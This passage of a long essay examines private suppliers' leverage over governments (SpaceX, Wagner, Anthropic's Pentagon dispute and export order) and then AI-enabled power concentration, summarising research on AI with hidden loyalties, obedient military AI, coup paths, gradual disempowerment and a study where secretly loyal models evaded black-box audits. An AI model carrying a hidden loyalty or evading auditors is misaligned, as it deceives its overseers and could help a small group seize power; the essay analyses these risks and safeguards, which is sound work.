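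Trump didn't carry out his threat either. The Wall Street Journal reported that July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to NASA and the Pentagon to cancel. Musk also had a lot to lose, since the government is a major customer and could have sued SpaceX for breaking its contract. Neither man seems to have won a concession with his threat.

The quarrel worried officials at NASA and the Pentagon, who urged SpaceX's rivals to speed up work on their own rockets and spacecraft, according to the Washington Post. A supplier that threatens to leave gives its customer a reason to pay for an alternative, but SpaceX's rivals have since had so many failures that NASA and the Pentagon still can't do without SpaceX.

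### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had much less to bargain with. SpaceX sent Starlink terminals within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine's army soon relied on them to direct troops, artillery and drones. Ukraine could not quickly replace the network and had no legal power over an American company.

Accounts differ on what Musk did that September. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to switch off, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because he feared a major escalation of the war. Isaacson accepted the correction. But in July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had also shut down existing coverage that September,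 during a Ukrainian advance in the Kherson region, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

It matters which account is right, because refusing to extend a service is a milder use of power than cutting off one that soldiers are already using. In both accounts, though, one executive made the decision during a battle, and Ukraine could only ask him to reconsider.

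SpaceX found it harder to put pressure on Washington. In September 2022 it told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for Ukraine's service indefinitely. CNN published the request in October, and after a public outcry Musk dropped it within days. By June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract for the service, though it kept the terms secret.

The uncertainty remained even with a contract. Ukraine had been using Starshield, the military version of the service, to guide drones against Russian supply lines up to 200 km behind the front, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*. On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals stopped working when moving faster than 100 miles (160 km) an hour, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in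 military communications, said that the armed forces had received no warning and that the timing was political. Troops near Huliaipole cancelled some missions, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). Marszałkowski (2026), in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*, describes unconfirmed reports of failures at 60 to 70 km/h, which would also have affected ordinary reconnaissance drones.

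Full speed returned after ten days, as Ukraine's defence minister confirmed (RFE/RL, *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*). Musk had earlier said that the US government decides such limits. Afterwards, he wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced" its terms and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*).

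Those claims differ on who was in charge. If Washington chose the limit, the American government was using a private network to restrict an ally's army. That is plausible, since Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised cutting off Starlink during talks over Ukraine's minerals, though Musk denied the report. If SpaceX chose the limit, a company changed what an army could do during a war. Ukraine would have had to persuade different people in each case, and it may not have known which.

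### A supplier with its own army

The Wagner Group, a mercenary company run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, could withhold its soldiers from the Russian state, its customer, or turn them against it. Wagner did much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, which Russia took in May 2023. President Vladimir Putin later said the state had paid more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, for Wagner's fighters in one year. In June 2023 the defence ministry told volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Signing would have ended Prigozhin's control of his men, and he refused.

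Prigozhin began his mutiny on 23 June. The next day his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 km of Moscow. They shot down several Russian aircraft on the way. Putin called the mutiny treason, but that evening he accepted a deal in which Prigozhin would turn back, move to Belarus and escape prosecution.

Putin made the first concession, but Prigozhin gave up his leverage when he turned his column around. The ministry took Wagner's heavy weapons over the following weeks, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August. American officials suspected a deliberate explosion, but the Kremlin denied involvement.

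The mutiny fits the warning by Hart and colleagues about private armies. Putin could recover because his regular army was much larger and didn't join the revolt.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over Claude is the best documented of these cases because it went to court. Much of the evidence is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

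These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model the military had already installed. The department had accepted the limits when it gave the company a Top Secret clearance and one of its July 2025 AI contracts.

That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

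Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

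Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the government had never applied that label to an American company before. Yet Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which suggests roughly how long he thought it would take to replace Claude.

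Anthropic could withhold its consent to two uses, and in time it could withhold new models. The government could withhold its own business, and it also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic feared this would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, much more than the contract at stake was worth.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

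Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law behind the designation covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term is nothing like sabotage. She also cited an email of 4 March, a day after the designation, in which the Pentagon's negotiator told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers.

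The other designation rested on a 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., could review it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the judges weighed one company's financial loss against interference with military purchasing during a war.

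On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. The majority held that the 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

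Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant something deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and becoming a national security threat.

The majority's point about new versions is a good one, because an AI company does keep control after a sale through training, but it applies to every AI company. Anthropic differed by refusing the Pentagon's term, so on the majority's reading any contractor that insists on an unwelcome term could risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the precedent troubling for that reason.

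Both rulings stand for now, because the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects its business elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

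Neither side has given way on the two limits. Anthropic lost the military as a customer, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, giving the military another supplier.

### The export order

On 12 June 2026 the government used a different power against Anthropic. The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

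The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and made it help with a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, unlike the supply chain label. Commerce can restrict technology exports by letter, without consulting the public first, and it had already done so for advanced chips. It is less clear that a foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server is receiving an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

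About two weeks later, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again by 1 July. Some critics suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it. But the government also pressured OpenAI into limiting the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although Trump's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

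Amodei had argued a few days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with independent testing and protection against political favouritism. The government then imposed a block on his company without either safeguard.

### A private veto or a check on government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The serious argument behind the accusation is that Americans can vote out the politicians who decide how their army fights, but not a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon or decline its business. He objects to a supplier that sells the military something essential and then keeps control over its lawful uses.

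Private limits can also delay the state when it needs to act quickly. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If dozens of suppliers had such rules, a commander might need permission from several companies before acting.

Like Anthropic, Musk turned down a military request involving Crimea because he thought the result would be too dangerous. Anyone who defends one refusal and condemns the other needs a reason besides agreeing with the cause.

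Those who see refusal as a check reply that "lawful" can permit a great deal when a technology is new. For example, American agencies have legally bought location data from people's phones, and AI could turn millions of such records into a detailed account of where each person goes and whom they meet, a kind of surveillance Congress never voted for. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a product fails. Nobody would say a manufacturer was taking over military decisions if it refused to certify a missile for use in heavy rain, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a similar warning about reliability.

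Refusals also make abuse harder, because officials who want to misuse public power usually need help from other people, any of whom may refuse. If the government can ruin any company that says no, it removes one of those obstacles.

This is a persuasive argument against punishing companies that refuse, but companies are still not dependable safeguards. A firm can change its mind when it needs money, and a rival can take the work, as OpenAI did. Anthropic's refusal mostly gained time and publicity. Only Congress or the courts could turn its two limits into rules that bind every supplier.

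### Telling the two apart

Three facts help to distinguish a refusal that checks the government from one that vetoes its policy, whether or not one agrees with the supplier's motives. If the supplier stated its terms in advance, the government could have bought from someone else. If a substitute exists, the refusal delays the government and costs it money, but elected officials still decide the policy. If a court can review the dispute, the supplier has to answer for breaking its contract and the government has to justify any punishment.

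| Dispute | Terms known in advance? | Substitute? | Court review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 2022 | Disputed | None at the same scale | No practical route for Ukraine |
| Wagner, 2023 | No | The regular army | No |
| Dragon, 2025 | No | Seats on Russian spacecraft | Possible, but slow |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | Yes | Other AI companies, within about six months | Yes, over several months |
| Starshield, 2026 | Musk cited SpaceX's terms; Ukraine had no warning | None ready | No practical route for Ukraine |

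By these tests, Anthropic's refusal comes closest to a check. Its limits were in a contract that officials could read, unlike any hidden loyalties that a developer might train into a model. But this result depends heavily on whether the Pentagon had substitutes. If Claude had been the only model good enough, Anthropic's two limits, even openly stated, would have let it set national policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons until it changed its mind.

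The state can defuse a dispute with a supplier by finding a substitute, as it did in an earlier case. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to get into the phone and dropped the case, so Apple never had to write the software.

The government's response needs limits too. The Pentagon can stop buying Claude without stopping other companies from buying it, and Lin and the appeals judges all accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Hegseth's wider ban went well beyond that choice, and government lawyers later conceded that it had no basis in statute.

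### Who has the upper hand

The United States has mostly held its own against its suppliers because it can block exports, bar a company from contracts and prosecute its executives. These powers also take effect faster than a company can challenge them in court. Anthropic lost its two best models in an evening, and it was still fighting the Pentagon's label eight months after suing. Ukraine had no such power over SpaceX and had to wait. A state's position therefore depends on whether the supplier falls under its laws, as well as on whether the state can buy the same thing elsewhere.

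But public disputes are a misleading sample of disagreements. A government is more likely to start a fight when losing would do it little harm, and an official who knows a supplier is irreplaceable will probably accept its terms before anyone outside hears of a disagreement. Trump's officials seem to have done something similar when they looked for SpaceX contracts to cancel and left most in place.

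Suppose losing a supplier would cost a government $1 billion a month. If a replacement is six months away, the government should refuse any demand that would cost it more than $6 billion. If a replacement is five years away, it might accept demands costing up to $60 billion, even though its laws and courts are the same.

Legal powers are also weaker against such a supplier. The government could probably order a company to keep selling the model or rocket it already makes. Making the company's engineers build a good successor would be much harder, and they might resign if the government took the company over. Prosecuting the executives or banning the product could stop the service the government is trying to protect. Putin could break up Wagner because he had another army, and the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it had OpenAI.

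## Advanced AI and the step to lasting control

Some researchers think advanced AI could eventually leave a state with no second army or rival supplier to turn to. A private supplier, or a leader using its products, might then hold power that no election, court or mutiny could end.

Nobody has used AI to gain lasting control so far. The argument that someone might has four steps: a private actor performs state functions, AI replaces the people who could refuse orders, overseers lose the skill to check the AI, and it becomes impossible to remove whoever controls it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in a chain like this needs separate support, because evidence for one doesn't establish the rest.

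### What must be true at each step

A private actor gains little lasting power from running a state function unless that function helps people take or keep control, as weapons, police records and payment systems do. The actor also has to control how the system behaves after the government has bought it. AI suppliers have only part of that control today. Anthropic, for example, decided how to train each new version of Claude but could not change or shut down the copies the US military had installed.

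AI can replace people who might refuse an order only if it does their work well enough and obeys the orders they would have rejected. The cancelled humanities grants are an early and partial example. Without ChatGPT, the two DOGE employees would have needed many more readers, some of whom might have objected or gone to the press.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The order has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of succeeding. If AI that always obeys replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and a coup can usually survive one refusal. Still, a leader may not need to replace everyone to make refusal much less likely.

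Governments can weaken these human checks without very advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help authoritarian rule under different kinds of government, including democracies. It finds the same features in all of them, such as overreliance on automation, large merged databases and gaps in oversight, and notes that the systems need not be accurate or advanced. The comparison identifies risky designs better than it measures how much freedom people lost because of them.

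Overseers can no longer check an AI system when they can't tell whether its work is sound and can't find independent help. In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, if a supplier's system is informed 99% of the time and the agency only 5% of the time, the system in effect makes 94% of the decisions. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a situation in which officials keep signing decisions but the machines they depend on determine which policies are feasible.

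Oversight may fail first inside AI companies, because regulators can't check systems they don't know exist. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and that outsiders know very little about how they use them.

The last step requires removal to be impossible, not just slow or expensive. An agency that needs five years to change suppliers is in a weak position, but it can still change them. Even the East India Company's rule didn't meet this condition, because Parliament could have ended that rule sooner. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, handing decisions to machines does not permanently disempower people while they can still overrule or replace the machines, or use institutions to change the arrangement.

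### How a small group could seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how someone might deliberately complete the chain. Even dictators, they note, need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. They argue that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. They identify three ways AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025 could remove this protection.

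An AI workforce could become openly loyal to one leader before anyone plans a coup. In one scenario, a military facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. In another, engineers at an AI company want ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff. Managers object that the limits would reduce productivity, so the system follows any legal order, including some that could later help someone take power.

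AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. In 2025, an executive would have needed help from technical staff to build in such a loyalty, and those staff might have noticed or objected. That protection weakens as companies need fewer people to develop their AI.

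Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Development is expensive, so few organisations can compete, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull further ahead. Safety measures can also narrow access. A company that withholds a model from the public because the model could help hackers may still let its own executives use it, and officials may demand access for national security reasons. Those few people would have help with strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking that nobody else could match.

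Each of these makes the others easier. For example, someone with exclusive access to a superb AI adviser could ask it how to persuade a government to buy systems that answer to one person. Once in power, a ruler could use those systems to replace even the allies who had helped, leaving no inner circle to turn on the ruler. This is the main reason to think such a regime could last longer than past dictatorships.

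### The paths open to a company head and a head of state

A head of state who wants to seize more power already commands the army and the civil service, and mainly needs them to obey unlawful orders. The head of an AI company may have the most capable AI but has no army and no legal right to rule, so the two would probably try to take power in different ways.

| Path | Who could most easily use it | What the path needs | Must the company serve the state first? |
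|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI that openly obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | Autonomous forces already in service | No, and the supplier may know nothing of the plan |
| Military AI with a hidden loyalty | Company head | Autonomous forces that use or were designed by the company's AI | Yes, directly or through other suppliers |
| Hacking military AI | Either, with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else | Autonomous forces already in service | No |
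| Secretly building a new force | Either | Automated weapons research and manufacturing | No |
| Removing checks on power from inside government | Head of state | Exclusive access to advanced AI, or loyal AI in place of officials | No, since a government could build its own |

Only the hidden loyalty path clearly requires a company to gain a position inside the state first. A rule that kept private firms out of military AI would block that path but leave the others open. It might even help a president who wanted obedient forces, because a government laboratory would have a harder time refusing the president than a private company would.

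Secretly building a new armed force seems the hardest path to complete. Forethought imagines a company that automates physical work as well as research, becomes very rich, and uses its factories to make small armed drones when the government tries to break it up. The force would not have to match a national army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. But factories need land, electricity and materials, and a government already trying to break up the company would presumably be watching its factories.

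Removing checks from inside government needs less new technology. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff to enforce every rule. With cheap AI labour, a president could enforce tax or licensing rules selectively against opponents, or expand surveillance without hiring anyone who might object. Replacing officials at an electoral commission would be especially dangerous because their job is partly to resist the president. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also considers such consolidation probably more plausible than a coup.

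A supplier could be important to a president's plan without being in charge of it. Musk's staff at DOGE mostly increased the president's power, and an AI company could do the same by selling obedient systems to whoever held office. The company might think of itself as an ordinary contractor.

### When states stop needing their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to earn taxable income, serve as soldiers and police, and write and apply laws. If AI does more of this work, states have less to lose by ignoring people, even if people keep the right to vote and protest.

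Each decision along the way could be reasonable. A tax office that automates its work saves public money, a court that uses AI may settle small claims sooner, and an army that uses robots loses fewer soldiers. Officials who hesitate may also fall behind a rival country or company that does not. Citizens could become powerless even if nobody involved wants that.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to make the government regulate AI companies before the process goes too far. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so people may lose influence over all three together. Companies that need few workers can spend their profits on political influence. A government that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to resist them, and AI-written news and entertainment can change what voters want.

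Oil states are the usual comparison, since rulers who can live on oil revenue often pay less attention to taxpayers. Norway is a more encouraging case, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so it only partly shows what would happen to a state that did not need them in any of these roles.

This differs from a coup because even company heads could end up with little control, as competition might force them to leave more and more decisions to AI. There would be no conspirators to catch. People would be unable to reverse the process because they would no longer have labour or taxes to withhold.

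The gradual and deliberate routes could also combine. Hadshar described one such scenario to the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. In it, Americans still vote, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best state payments. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Voters have little reason to complain because elections continue and many of them are getting richer.

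*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That is far from certain. Before they lose that influence, millions of newly unemployed voters might elect a government that restricts AI. The gradual accounts are less convincing about why people would let the process finish than about why governments might come to need people less.

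### How 272 experts rated the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, over three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

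"Power centralization" came out as one of the most serious risks:

| | Experts' answers on power centralization |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 (the highest for any risk was 3.49) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no new measures | 18% |
| The same chance with practical, cost-effective measures | 11% |
| Share of experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5%, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8% |

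The 18% covers more than the chance that someone seizes permanent power, because the category's full name was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and it included growing inequality. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, or led to something like a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected AI to make a few companies rich at everyone else's expense could therefore give a high number without expecting a coup.

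The panel probably also leaned towards worry. Many experts volunteered, they rated only risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Comparing the risks is more useful than looking at the percentages alone, because the same biases affect all 24 estimates to some extent. Experts thought practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by about seven percentage points, compared with about ten for an AI race between companies or states. One expert explained that the organisations building AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it, which technical fixes do little to change.

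### Why lasting control may never come

States still have armies, police and courts, and they can search an AI company's offices and arrest its executives. Anthropic lost its best products in one evening under the June 2026 export order. A company that a government can restrict that quickly is far from ruling anyone.

This is a very good reason to doubt that a company head could seize power soon. That reason weakens if the army and police come to rely on the company's AI, because the government would then need the company's cooperation to act against it. It also doesn't apply to a head of state, who already commands both. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes the export order as a sign that AI is advancing much faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

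Competition offers some protection too. When several companies have similarly capable AI, none can easily overpower the others, and each has a reason to expose a rival's misconduct. Governments can also use one company's models to check another's. Forethought says the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, so it opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

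But rivals limit a company head more than they limit a president. If one company refuses to build obedient systems for the government, a competitor may build them instead. Competition between countries can make this worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders in an arms race will inevitably prefer AI to human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper. "Inevitably" is too strong, since commanders also want weapons they can trust, but an arms race does push them to replace people who can refuse orders.

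Organisations may also change too slowly for any of this to happen suddenly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

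AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but its performance on open-ended tasks appears to be lagging further behind. In one experiment, leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Running a country is also extremely open-ended, so if an aspiring dictator replaced the civil service with today's AI, much of the government would probably stop working.

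Yet some of the work that would help someone take power is easy to check. It's easy to tell, for instance, whether a program got into a computer system or a drone reached its target. One office can also change quickly while the government as a whole changes slowly. DOGE's staff, for example, used AI on the humanities agency's grants without waiting for the agency to adopt it.

On balance, Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons to expect some warning before AI could run most of a state. Their argument is less reassuring about a leader who wants to stop parts of the state from working, which takes far less skill than running it. It also fits the gradual account fairly well, since a slow loss of influence can still be permanent.

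Another objection is that almost nobody would benefit from such extreme concentration, not even most of today's rich and powerful, so people should unite to prevent it. Hadshar takes this seriously but told Qureshi that people might fail to act in time. AI could change the balance of power faster than legislatures respond, and secret deals might look like ordinary corruption until it was too late. War or mass unemployment could distract people, and some might accept the new order because it made them richer.

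Hadshar is less worried about the AI that existed when she gave the interview. If capabilities had stopped there, she said, she would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range. Her fear of something unprecedented depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

### Which safeguards would break the chain

Each safeguard protects against some steps and does little about others, so a government would need several.

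| Safeguard | What it would prevent | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | One company becoming impossible to remove | In use for cloud services and ordinary AI models, untested for autonomous forces |
| AI that puts the law above its leaders | Leaders replacing people who would refuse unlawful orders | Companies test whether models refuse harmful requests, but nobody has tested one in a real constitutional crisis |
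| Outside audits | Overseers missing a hidden loyalty | Early experiments, with some serious failures |
| Shared access to capable AI | Overseers knowing far less than those they oversee | Common for commercial models, untested as a check on a leader with better AI |
| Limits on what one person may command | One person controlling enough force for a coup | Familiar in human armies, untested with fully autonomous ones |

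Hiring several suppliers is a safeguard only if they are independent. A government might buy drones from three manufacturers and later find that all three had used the same company's AI to design them. Forethought therefore recommends that different AI companies provide the models behind military systems. This safeguard may fail even when a government pays for it. The US government paid several space launch companies for years and still ended up relying on one.

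Training AI to put the law above its leaders' orders would restore some of the protection that people provide when they refuse illegal orders. In the earlier example, AI replaced 90 people who each had a 5% chance of refusing. If every machine runs the same model, they will probably all make the same choice, so the model would have to refuse about 99% of the time to protect the public as well as those 90 people did. A leader could also keep rewording the order. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is almost 10%, so the model would also need to report attempts to someone the leader doesn't control.

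The law is often unclear in the cases that matter most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a legislature may both claim to be acting legally, and AI would have to follow one of them or neither. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A simple rule is easier to test, but it could still have dangerous exceptions, and a president could gain a lot of power without firing on anyone.

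Audits are the safeguard with the most direct evidence, and that evidence isn't encouraging. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gave test models a hidden loyalty and found that it could escape auditors who judged the models only by their answers. Auditors would do better with access to a model's internal workings and to records of how the company trained it. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, so governments may have to require that access. Hadshar also warned that checking some companies for hidden loyalties could make it more likely that someone else seizes power.

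Sharing capable AI with legislators, judges, auditors and journalists would help them check those who already have it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the supplier's share of decisions would fall from 94% to 10% if the agency had equally good help from an independent source and was informed 90% of the time. That assumes officials can understand and use the help. Some capabilities, such as the ability to design weapons, are too dangerous to share widely. For those, Forethought proposes that several government bodies supervise a small number of users.

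Limits on command could take two forms. Different officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general would have to persuade many people to move a large force. Or a large group of machines could require approval from several people before acting together, perhaps with a court able to block unlawful orders. Both limits would slow an army down, so commanders will resist them if an enemy has none. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes that countries insist on human control of one another's weapons, on the grounds that an enemy's soldiers may be more merciful than its machines.

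Companies need limits on their own leaders as well. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on who may use a company's most advanced systems internally, a board to oversee that use, and reports to selected government agencies before that use begins. An executive could weaken a board that the company had set up voluntarily. A legal requirement would be harder to remove, and the members of Congress who have proposed bills on frontier AI could include one.

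Leaders who want more power have a reason to remove these safeguards. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its contract terms and quickly found another supplier, so Forethought seems optimistic in hoping that some safeguards will survive because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms alone. Forethought argues more convincingly that many people who would take power if it were easily available might never set out to remove several well-established obstacles first, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some attempts.

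Governments and companies could test these safeguards before a crisis. Forethought proposes that AI companies have a team try to defeat all of their protections at once, under conditions as realistic as possible. An army could similarly issue a fake unlawful order during an exercise and record which people and AI systems refused it.

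## Legal checks on private administrators

Most of those AI safeguards don't exist yet, but people who exercise public power are already subject to laws on conflicts of interest, records, dismissal and damages. In the United States, whether many of these laws apply depends on a person's legal status rather than the work the person does.

When a guard beats a prisoner, the prisoner's legal options depend on who employs the guard and whether the prison is state or federal. If the guard works for a state, the prisoner can sue over the violation of constitutional rights, but the guard may claim qualified immunity, which defeats the suit unless earlier law had clearly established that the conduct was illegal. The Supreme Court decided in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997) that guards employed by a company running a state prison can't use that defence. Under *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), a prisoner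 in a company-run federal prison generally can't bring the constitutional claim against the guard and has to rely on state injury law.

### The duties of four people with the same aim

Office work follows the same pattern. If someone reviews a federal agency's grants and wants some cancelled, the main duties federal law places on that person would vary as follows.

| | Lobbyist | Contractor | Special government employee | Senate-confirmed officer |
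|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Quarterly public reports on clients, issues and money | A public database lists contracts and payments | Usually a confidential report to ethics officials | A public report on personal finances |
| Conflicts of interest | No duty to put the public first, but bribery and gift rules apply | Procurement rules and the contract restrict some conflicts | A crime to work on matters affecting one's own finances, unless an official waives the ban; may keep a private job | The same criminal ban; usually has to sell conflicting holdings |
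| Public records | Only what agencies hold | Mostly only what reaches the agency | Open to requests at an agency, closed for years at a purely advisory White House unit | Agency records open to requests, with exemptions |
| Removal | By the client | By the agency, sometimes at a high cost | By the agency or the president | By the president, or by Congress through impeachment |
| Liability | Fines, and prison for corrupt breaches of disclosure law | Ordinary lawsuits, and triple damages for defrauding the government | The government normally pays for negligence at work | The same |

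Special government employees face the weakest legal checks. They can hold as much practical power as a confirmed officer without disclosing their finances to the public. The criminal ban on conflicts of interest is strict as written, but only the Justice Department can prosecute violations, and its leaders answer to the same president they serve. In February 2025, the White House press secretary said that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to decide whether he had one.

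The law also treats a contractor differently from its owner. Federal contractors may not contribute to federal candidates or super PACs, but the owner of an incorporated contractor may. SpaceX, a federal contractor, therefore could not legally have made the political donations that Musk made in 2024.

### Britain's public-function test

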